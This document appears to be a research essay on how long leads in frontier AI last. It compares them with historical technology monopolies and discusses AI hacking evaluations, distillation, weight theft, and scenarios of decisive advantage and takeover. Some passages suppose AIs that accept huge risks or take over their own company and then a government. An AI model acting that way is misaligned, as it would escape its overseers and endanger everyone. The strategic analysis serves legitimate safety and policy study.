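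The examples cannot show how long that life is. Merton pointed out that historians know which scientists made the same discovery but usually don't know how many others tried and failed. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks for studies that cover whole fields instead of famous cases. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. Only 1.2 per cent said this had happened to their current project, which suggests a rate of about 2.5 per cent over a whole project. In structural biology, two or more teams independently worked out the same protein structure in 2.9 per cent of cases. Disputes over who invented something first involved about 0.02 per cent of successful American patent applications.

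If the chance that someone repeats a discovery is *p* each year, the chance that nobody has done so after *t* years is

(1 − *p*)*ᵗ*

If *p* is 2 to 3 per cent, a discovery has a 54 to 67 per cent chance of going unrepeated for twenty years. But important problems attract more people. In the structural biology data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy therefore also assumes a rate of 10 per cent for important ideas, which lowers the twenty-year chance to 12 per cent. *p* can also change suddenly, as it did for Szilard's chain reaction when news of fission spread.

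If outsiders had a 2.5 per cent chance each year of matching Cocks's method, they would have had only about an 8 per cent chance of doing so as quickly as they did. At 10 per cent a year, the chance would have been 30 per cent. The 16 years outsiders took to rediscover differential cryptanalysis would be unremarkable at the lower rate and fairly unlikely at the higher one. Clancy distinguishes ideas that people can see will be important from those they cannot. This may explain part of the contrast, since Diffie and Hellman were already looking for a way to avoid delivering keys.

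A barrier between research communities can preserve a lead for decades, even when each side has many good scientists. Clancy cites the American mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer. When contact with Soviet mathematicians opened up around 1990, he found that they had done extensive work on such problems.

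### What goes with long and short leads

When a lead was short, a capable rival was usually trying hard to catch up. This pattern has the most support, from the atomic and hydrogen bombs, H2S, and the space and missile races Bostrom discusses. Most of this evidence, however, comes from two superpowers during the Cold War, whose gaps ranged from one month to five years.

Difficulty of manufacture seems to lengthen a lead, but stealth is the only evidence that it can do so by more than a few years. The atomic bomb also required enormous factories, yet the Soviet Union matched it in four years. A captured radar device helped Germany far more than the F-117 shot down in 1999 helped anyone who studied it. Germany already had magnetrons and a radar industry, and it was copying a single device rather than a whole aircraft.

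Ideas that need no factory can spread quickly, as public-key cryptography and the SHA flaw did, but differential cryptanalysis, the only other case, stayed secret much longer. The small number of cryptographers outside government in the 1970s cannot fully explain this, because the same community rediscovered public-key cryptography within a few years.

The main examples of long concealment are Ultra and Crypto AG, whose targets trusted machines that they had not tested well enough to find the weakness. Stealth and Venona lasted for decades without concealment, stealth because it was hard to match and Venona because it worked on old telegrams.

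## How long leads in frontier AI have lasted, 2020 to 2026

Leads in frontier AI have been much shorter than most of the historical monopolies. The first rival has usually caught up within a year, and sometimes within weeks. In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by three to ten months, depending on who measured and how. Most of these figures start from the day a company released or announced a model, because companies rarely reveal when they first had it working.

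### GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first reasoning model

OpenAI published GPT-3, the first language model to write convincingly on almost any subject, in May 2020. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities study of nine such models, found that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, had produced a better one, Gopher, seven months later. DeepMind did not publish Gopher until December 2021, so OpenAI's lead had been over for a year before outsiders knew. The first openly released model as good as GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, came out in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3.

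OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Google announced in December 2023 that its Gemini Ultra had beaten GPT-4 on most standard tests, and Anthropic made a similar claim for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. That gives a lead of nine to twelve months. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. Counting from then would add seven months, but Google and Anthropic also had their models for some time before announcing them.

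Open-weight models again took longer. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4 scores 126 on it. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, scores 133, so open-weight models took at most 21 months to pass GPT-4. Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, had come close in April 2024, scoring 121.

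The next big advance spread faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Just over four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. An analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Several other laboratories had reasoning models within months.

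SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, thinks these episodes fit a cycle better than a steady trend. One laboratory finds something new and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. If so, an average lag hides how much the gap varies, from wide just after a breakthrough to narrow just before the next one. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of results on 17 tests, supports this view, finding that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around the release of R1.

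### How far open-weight and Chinese models trailed in 2026

Many of the best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so estimates of the open-weight lag and the Chinese lag often describe the same few models.

Epoch AI explains its method most fully. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11.

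The word "significantly" makes this a generous standard. The researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When they required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months.

On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scores 151.6. That is between the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), released in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released in November 2025. By score alone, the frontier had passed Kimi K2.6's level between five and eight and a half months earlier. The best public model that day scored 6 points higher than Kimi K2.6, and the gap grew to 8 points three days later, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

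Other groups have measured the lag with different tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, uses its own set of tests covering several kinds of ability. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to find the earliest closed model that had scored as high as each new open one. The comparison of 17 tests separates public tests, whose questions anyone can see, from private ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and also tested the models on simulated company networks.

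| What the test measured | Model that trailed | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI, January to May 2026) | best open-weight models | 4, or 6 by score alone |
| General ability (CAISI, April 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| General ability (yaroslavvb, June 2026) | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models?*) | best open models | 4 to 6 |
| Private tests (same comparison) | best open models | 8 to 10 |
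| Hacking (AISI, summer 2026) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Hacking (Epoch AI, October 2026) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Assembling furniture from photos (Epoch AI, September 2026) | open-weight models | about 7 |

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 come from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though still behind the leading American models.

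The difference between public and private tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so private tests are the better guide to how it handles new work. Epoch AI thinks makers of open models do this tuning more aggressively, and therefore expects its own figure to be somewhat too low.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's measured lag depends heavily on the test. AISI found it comparable on short hacking tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. On a long attack against a simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been the best model at hacking even when it was new. CAISI, using broader tests, estimated that DeepSeek's model was eight months behind.

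The gap can nearly disappear on tests that a company chooses itself. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with results on 35 tests. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The gap was much larger when British and American government testers asked Kimi K3 to write *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

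There is no clear evidence that the lag is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, then four months in early 2026. AISI found that the lag for hacking shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Epoch AI's later estimate for hacking is at the upper end of that range.

A lead of the same number of months is also a larger gap in ability when the frontier moves faster. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that leading models could reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind the frontier can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long.

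All these figures give the age of the frontier model that an open model has just matched. They don't measure how long an open model will take to match the best one available today. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with a model 3.4 months old, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

### Why a four-month lead in points lasted about a week

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, and the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had scored 169. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so the lead in time seems to be

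(174 − 169) / 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

But Epoch AI reported on 17 November that another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied it, so the public lead had lasted eight days at most.

The calculation correctly gives the time the whole field would normally need to advance by five points, but it doesn't measure how long Anthropic's lead lasted. OpenAI did not make four months of progress in the eight days between the two releases, so it must already have had GPT-6.2 Astra, or something close to it, when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Anthropic may therefore never have been the only company with a model that good.

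Five points is also a small difference on this index. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, the margin of error for a leading model typically spans about ten points. Two models' errors are partly correlated because the models took many of the same tests, so the uncertainty about the difference between them is smaller than that. Even so, a five-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better for any particular job.

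Converting score gaps into months works better for gaps that persist. Epoch AI's average open-weight gap of 8 points equals about seven months at a rate of progress of 14 points a year. That is close to the six months Epoch found by comparing scores alone, though well above its headline figure of four months.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

Any comparison of released models misses those that only their developers can use. According to *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025), when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it already had another model that could reach gold-medal standard in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and it did not plan to release that model for months. Delaney and Acharya also write that the models behind all the major AI products spend months inside the company before release, partly for safety tests.

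They expect companies to hold back more as AI becomes better at AI research. A company that sells access to such a model gives its competitors the same research help its own staff get. Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its own data, that outsiders could not use.

Unreleased models make it hard to say how long one developer is the only one with a capability. The lag between public releases understates the leader's lead only if the leader waits longer than its followers to release. If every company waits three months, the interval between two releases equals the interval between the two working versions. Leaders may well wait longer than open-weight developers, who attract users by releasing quickly, but outsiders don't have the dates to check.

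### Claude Mythos Preview and the models that matched it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It decided against a general release because it considered the model too powerful (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It gave access to a limited group of partners, who were to use the model for defence under an arrangement called Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026).

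AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack runs from first looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

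The network was easier to attack than most real ones. Nobody was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a route to the end. Mythos Preview also began with access to the network. It failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. By this test, Anthropic's lead lasted just over two weeks from the announcement. Most customers could not use Mythos Preview, but they could use GPT-5.5. Anthropic's caution kept Mythos Preview from people who might misuse it, but did not stop OpenAI from releasing a model that did as well on this test.

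In May AISI reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between three successes and six could easily be chance. "Cooling Tower" is better evidence that Anthropic had moved ahead again, since no model had completed it before. Anthropic made this advance without announcing a new model, so a list of release dates would miss it.

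Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to complete the attack, succeeding in one of ten attempts. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July, 100 days after Mythos Preview was announced, and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. By then four publicly available closed models had also completed the attack, and the best of them succeeded in seven of ten attempts.

One success in ten, like a country's first nuclear test, proves that something is possible but not that it works dependably. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then five months old. The leading American models averaged 28.5. The Chinese lag on this test was therefore more than five months, rather than 100 days, for anyone who needs an attack to succeed most of the time.

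Open-weight models have since become useful for real attacks. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser. The fixes were public, but users had not received them yet. Each exploit cost about $1,000.

"The Last Ones" had become too easy to show differences between the best models, so AISI built harder networks in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberate route in, according to the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

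GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and an error in the set-up gave it a head start. The National Cyber Security Centre still told organisations to reassess their defences now, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

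OpenAI had also warned that its models might be approaching the level it calls "Critical" for hacking. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower.

AISI tested only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy and expects to test other companies' models later, so nobody can yet say whether OpenAI has a lead or how long one would last. The results do show how fast the frontier moved: in less than eight months, the best known performance went from sometimes taking over a small, weakly defended network to always taking over a hardened one.

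### Two results that two companies reached at once

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The conjecture dates from the 1970s and is that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. The permanent is a sum of products of the numbers in a square table. The determinant is almost the same sum, but with half of the products subtracted, and it needs far fewer operations. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that both proofs came with computer-checkable versions.

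On 5 December the two companies said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected algorithms or reveal their methods.

Such pairs are good evidence that neither company was far ahead of the other. A company with a lead of a year or more in AI mathematics would probably have had the proof long before its competitor, and would have had strong reason to publish it. But the dates are weak evidence of which company was first, or by how much. If two teams finished on unrelated days in the same year, the chance of both finishing on the same day would be 1 in 365. It is much more likely that OpenAI already had a proof, or nearly had one, and published it because Anthropic had. OpenAI could have waited an hour or a month before publishing.

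The dates of the cryptographic discoveries are even less informative. The companies chose to announce them together and have not disclosed when each made its discovery, so one could have known months before the other.

Whether the discoveries were independent depends on the definition. According to the joint statement, the cryptographic weaknesses were rediscovered independently. For the proofs, comparing the two arguments would give better evidence than comparing their dates, since teams that don't copy each other often use different methods, as GCHQ and the American academics did. A rumour that a competitor was close could also have helped a team by showing that the problem was within reach, and would be harder to detect than copying.

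The discoveries are unlikely to be statistically independent. Both companies train similar models on much the same published mathematics, with comparable computing power, and both look for famous problems to solve. Their models therefore tend to become capable of solving a particular problem at about the same time. Similarly, news of fission in 1939 led physicists in different laboratories to make the same discoveries at about the same time. A laboratory with much less computing power, or a different approach, might not have found either result.

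People also notice when two companies make the same discovery because it is surprising. A fair estimate of how often AI companies duplicate each other's discoveries would need a count of the important results that only one company reached, and nobody has published such a count.

In the cryptographic case, as in the earlier secret cryptanalysis, the holders are keeping a method of attack to themselves. But IBM and the NSA kept even the existence of their method secret for 16 years, while Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly said that weaknesses exist, which gives other researchers a reason to look for them.

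### How leads leak

The lags would probably be longer if followers had to discover everything themselves. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with little computing power stay close to those with much more. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two leading Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

Publication is the oldest way for methods to spread. Researchers can often rebuild a method from a paper, or from what a product visibly does. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it, although little information was public. Knowing that something works can also help competitors, as the bombing of Hiroshima helped the Soviet bomb project. After OpenAI released o1, other laboratories knew that reasoning models were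 worth the effort.

Epoch AI points out that a competitor that understood everything about a new model on the day of its release would still have to train its own, which might take three months. DeepSeek took four months to release a model in response to o1, so it could have spent only a little time working out what OpenAI had done, unless it had started its own work before o1 came out.

People carry knowledge with them when they change jobs. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but many more have reasons to move from smaller companies to the leading ones. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Meta tried to catch up by hiring researchers from OpenAI and other competitors for a new laboratory in 2025. On 8 April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scores 155.1 on Epoch AI's index.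 The best public model at the time scored 157.7, a lead of about two months at the usual rate of progress. Meta also had enormous computing power, so the new hires don't fully explain this result.

A company can also train its model on a better model's answers, a practice the industry loosely calls *distillation*. In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or pieces of words, from its exchanges with Claude. A much smaller number, about 4 billion, is enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to another model.

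DeepSeek trained several smaller models on R1's answers and tested them on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition. R1 itself solved 79.8 per cent of the problems. A model with 32 billion weights came close, at 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion solved only 28.9 per cent.

Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can make up for part, but not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in computing. Distilled models may do well on familiar tests but worse elsewhere, and a follower's model still has to learn by trial and error to get good at long tasks. Of the channels, distillation is the most plausible explanation for why open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier, because it favours the follower. Publication and job changes also help leaders, who read their competitors' papers and hire their staff.

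Distillation depends on access to a model's answers, so it works less well on models that their developers hold back. A Chinese company could not easily train on Mythos Preview's answers, but it could use GPT-5.5, which was on the market and nearly as good at hacking.

Stealing the model weights would be the fastest way for a rival to close the lead. Delaney and Acharya argue that a country wanting to overtake the leader would have to steal a model before its public release, because stealing it afterwards would still leave the country months behind. They doubt that companies protect unreleased models well enough. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for AI developers, and the highest should stop the most capable state attackers. Google stated in 2025 that its protection for Gemini 2.5 was in line with level 2.

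Three security failures at AI companies between 2023 and 2025 were less serious than a theft of model weights would have been. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers designed their models. In January 2025 security researchers found a way into DeepSeek's databases. That July, an employee of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government office, accidentally published a credential that gave access to at least 52 language models at Elon Musk's company xAI. Someone with the credential could have queried the models and collected their answers, but could not have obtained the weights.

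## What the historical durations imply for AI leads

The history of secret monopolies supports a reassuring argument about AI:

1. Rivals matched or neutralised earlier decisive technologies, usually within years.
2. Leads in frontier AI last only months.
3. A few months are too short to turn a lead into a lasting advantage.
4. Therefore no single company or country is likely to dominate the rest for long through AI.

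Even the longest monopolies did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union or China. It was the only country with stealth aircraft for about 33 years and the only one with atomic bombs for four. Anyone who thinks a few months' lead in AI could be decisive has to explain what makes AI different.

One answer is that those monopolies set industrial powers against one another, and weaker societies have not always had time to catch up. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a country that alone had superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Commenters on Katja Grace's reading guide argued over the same example. Twice, a few hundred Spaniards defeated an empire of millions, but they had help from local rebels and from diseases to which they were immune, so better weapons were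 only part of the cause. The example still shows that the first step holds only while the followers are close enough behind to respond.

### What a six-month lead would be worth

The third step looks doubtful if AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI can do all AI research, better software alone could plausibly make progress faster and faster. According to a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that a machine that became superintelligent months before any other might have enough time to deal with its competitors. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects those who have superintelligence to "wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024).

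Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, claimed that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. His example is the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910. If future progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between three years and about four months would be equivalent to those thirty years. He put the chance that a single project would gain such an advantage at 30 per cent or more. He expected that a project could keep its lead because leaks and spying depend on people, who would not become ten times faster.

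The same arithmetic works from today's pace. At ten times that pace, a six-month lead is worth

0.5 years × 10 = 5 years of present progress

This assumes that the follower is still six calendar months behind after the speed-up. That would happen if the leader built an AI that did research ten times as fast and kept it to itself, and the follower needed another six months at the old pace to build its own. The leader would make five years of progress in the meantime.

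If both speed up at the same moment, the gap stays at six months of present progress. The follower then closes it in

0.5 years / 10 ≈ 18 days

Kokotajlo later realised he had confused these two cases and explained the mistake in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage). He compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Now suppose that 90 per cent of the leading car's acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars equally. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. In that case, the distance grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically.

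His model can be turned into a formula. Each project's pace is proportional to the number of ideas it can use. The leader finds a share *f* of its new ideas itself and keeps them secret, and the rest are public. If the follower is just as productive with the ideas it has, and also keeps its own discoveries secret, then once the pace has risen by a factor *s*, a lead that started as *L* becomes approximately

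*L* × *s*^(*f* − 1) on the calendar, or *L* × *s*^*f* in present progress

For a six-month lead and a tenfold speed-up, this gives:

| Share of new ideas the leader finds and keeps | Lead on the calendar | Lead in present progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 days | 6 months |
| 10% | 23 days | 7½ months |
| 30% | 36 days | 1 year |
| 50% | 58 days | 19 months |
| 100% | 6 months | 5 years |

The result depends mainly on *f*. Kokotajlo guessed that doing 30 per cent of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give one corporation a decisive strategic advantage. The formula gives this guess little support. At 30 per cent, a six-month lead would be worth two years of present progress even after a hundredfold speed-up, and a three-year lead would be worth twelve. Both are well short of the thirty years in his original argument, though that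 figure was rough.

It is also unclear which column matters more. A reader suggested to Kokotajlo that the power to dominate might depend on how many ideas ahead the leader is, rather than on how long the follower needs to catch up, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". If the reader is right, a leader could become more dangerous even as its lead on the calendar shrinks to weeks, though it would have to act within those weeks.

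The short lags measured up to 2026 suggest that followers still get most of what the leaders learn. In slides for a talk, Bostrom (2017) guessed that the gap between the leading developer and its nearest follower would be a couple of years if research were mostly closed, and a few months if it were very open. The actual gaps have been closer to a few months, even though the leading companies keep many of their methods secret. The gap could widen quickly if a company stopped selling its best model and used it only for its own research.

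### What would make a short lead decisive

Katzke and Futerman name two conditions for superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage. It would have to produce an extremely rapid leap in military capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual gains, and it would have to stop a nuclear power from credibly threatening to retaliate. Paul Christiano took a similar view of the first condition in the discussion of Grace's guide. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes could be decisive, especially if they surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

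A small difference in ability could sometimes have a large effect. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), gives the example of military planning. Some moves look attractive at first and turn out badly only several steps later. A planner who can see just far enough ahead can lure an opponent who cannot into making such moves, so a slightly better planning system could suddenly have options that the other side lacks.

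The second condition is harder to meet with a short lead. Missile submarines can retaliate after a nuclear attack because they are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast. The field would then make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. But someone would still have to build the sensors and spread them across the oceans, and a research lead of a few weeks or months would probably end long before that work was done.

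### Chips, weights and insiders

Many people compare AI to the atomic bomb, and the comparison holds in some respects. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, tracking where they are and preventing smuggling. The American and British attempt to buy up the world's uranium failed largely because the ore turned out to be common. Chips are easier to control in this respect because only a few companies can make the best ones.

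Uranium was also a better target for controls than chips are, because a bomb cannot explode without a minimum amount of fissile material. An AI developer with half as many chips can still train a weaker model or spend longer on training, and better methods reduce the number of chips it needs. Controls on chips are therefore more likely to keep a follower behind than to stop it entirely.

Model weights are like the blueprint of the bomb, except that they are also the finished product. Stealing them could therefore end sole possession in a day, which stealing bomb plans could not. The leader would keep some of its advantage, because it would still have its staff, its chips and whatever it was training next. The most damaging theft would be of a model that can do AI research, since it would give the follower the same research speed-up as the leader.

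Like Klaus Fuchs, a holder's employee could help a rival catch up, by copying the weights or describing the training methods. An employee could also do what William Weisband did and warn the target, for example by telling a government that the holder's AI had found flaws in its software. Hendrycks and colleagues add a third kind of insider, who secretly damages the training data or the weights.

An AI that does research could help its owner stay ahead. Atomic bombs did not help the Americans design better bombs or slow down Soviet physicists, and stealth aircraft did not design their successors. Such an AI could also advance many fields at once. Pruet and colleagues observe that frontier models have tended to improve in mathematics, coding, writing and other tasks at the same time, so the first group to cross one important threshold may be the first to cross many. None of the historical monopolies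 worked like this, which is the best reason to doubt that we can learn much about advanced AI from how long they lasted.

### Easy to reinvent or hard to build

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that AI resembles the stealth bomber more than the atomic bomb. A country either has atomic bombs or does not, whereas a country two years behind in AI still has AI, only slightly worse. He makes an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which an AI that crosses some threshold improves itself without limit. He doubts this will happen, because computing power often limits progress.

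He is right that AI comes in degrees, but a technology can improve by degrees and still leave the second-best side almost helpless. Stealth, his example of a harmless gap, shows this. He writes that America's enemies had planes that were slightly less stealthy, but more than thirty years passed before any rival flew a stealth fighter, and Iraq shot down no stealth aircraft in 1991.

AI has so far spread much more like public-key cryptography than like stealth aircraft. Academics rediscovered public-key cryptography after GCHQ had invented it in secret, because they were working on the same problems. AI researchers outside the leading company are doing the same, though unlike those academics they also need a great many chips. The closest followers have the industry and experienced staff that those trying to copy stealth lacked, and they can buy much of what they are missing.

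The closest match to a frontier AI lead may be H2S, the British bombing radar. Germany already had the engineers and industry to copy it, and Britain's lead lasted six to ten months, about as long as many AI leads.

This could change if training a frontier model became so expensive that only one or two countries could afford it. Pruet and colleagues think other nations might then fall further behind. But AI could also shorten leads by making secrets easier to rediscover. Pruet and colleagues cite GCHQ's invention as a secret that a clever enough person, or a good enough AI, could find without spying. A lead that once lasted several years might then last only until a competitor's model worked on the same problem.

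### Whether the holder would use its lead

While the United States alone had atomic bombs, it did not attack the Soviet Union. In another post, *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to bomb the Soviet Union in 1947 and "win automatically". Alexander thinks the logic was sound and that moral restraint prevented an attack.

The United States had so few bombs and trained crews in 1947 that it could not have been sure of winning a war. A commenter on Grace's guide made the related objection that the Soviet Union had survived losing a large part of its territory and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942. American restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do with a decisive advantage.

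There are several reasons to expect less restraint with AI. Alexander suggests that a superintelligence might bring about a bloodless regime change, which would remove much of the moral objection to using it. A lead that lasts weeks also puts more pressure on its holder to act than one that lasts years. And the holder might not be a cautious government. Another commenter argued that the United States would never have accepted a 50% chance of destruction for a 50% chance of ruling the world, but that an AI indifferent to risk might. Kokotajlo worries less about a company fighting the American government than about a company using AI-assisted lobbying to take over the government from within, perhaps after its own AIs have taken over the company.

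However, uncertainty about its lead could restrain the leading company. AI companies cannot see their competitors' unreleased models, and OpenAI may already have had a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.2 when Anthropic released it. A company in that position would be foolish to risk everything on the assumption that it is ahead.

### Sabotage by rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals would not wait to find out what a leader intended. A country that controlled a superintelligence could impose its will on the others, and a country that lost control of one could endanger everybody. Other governments would have reason to stop the project in either case, and they could choose from a range of methods:

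- spying on the developers
- secretly corrupting the training data or the weights
- openly attacking the cooling or power supply of a data centre by computer
- bombing it

Such a project would be hard to protect. Above-ground data centres cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. A buried data centre would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. A government that expects its rivals to wreck the project has little reason to start it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already exists.

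States have planned such attacks more often than they have succeeded at them. British and American officers never carried out their plan to contaminate the calcium from Bitterfeld. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They also cite Stuxnet, a computer program meant to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. None of the nine monopolies compared earlier ended through sabotage.

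A saboteur also has to know when to act, and the CIA's forecasts of the Soviet bomb show how hard that can be. AI could be even harder to judge, because it might make major discoveries inside a data centre with very little for outsiders to see. Pruet and colleagues consider this an open question. If the final leap took weeks, a rival might notice it too late, but a rival that acted on a false alarm could start a war over an ordinary commercial project. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was keeping to the rules.

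The threat is also believable only if AI advances suddenly. Pruet and colleagues consider two countries, one permanently behind. The weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but it has a strong incentive to strike first if they arrive abruptly and are decisive. Sabotage would thus be most likely when the reassuring argument is weakest, which supports Hendrycks and colleagues.

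Katzke and Futerman, who wrote a few months earlier, start from the same incentives but expect danger rather than stability. They argue that a rival might wrongly bet that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories would lead only to a limited war. They think countries would do better to agree not to build superintelligence and to check that everyone complies, which they believe could work because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That distinction seems doubtful while the most capable models come from companies that also sell them to the public.

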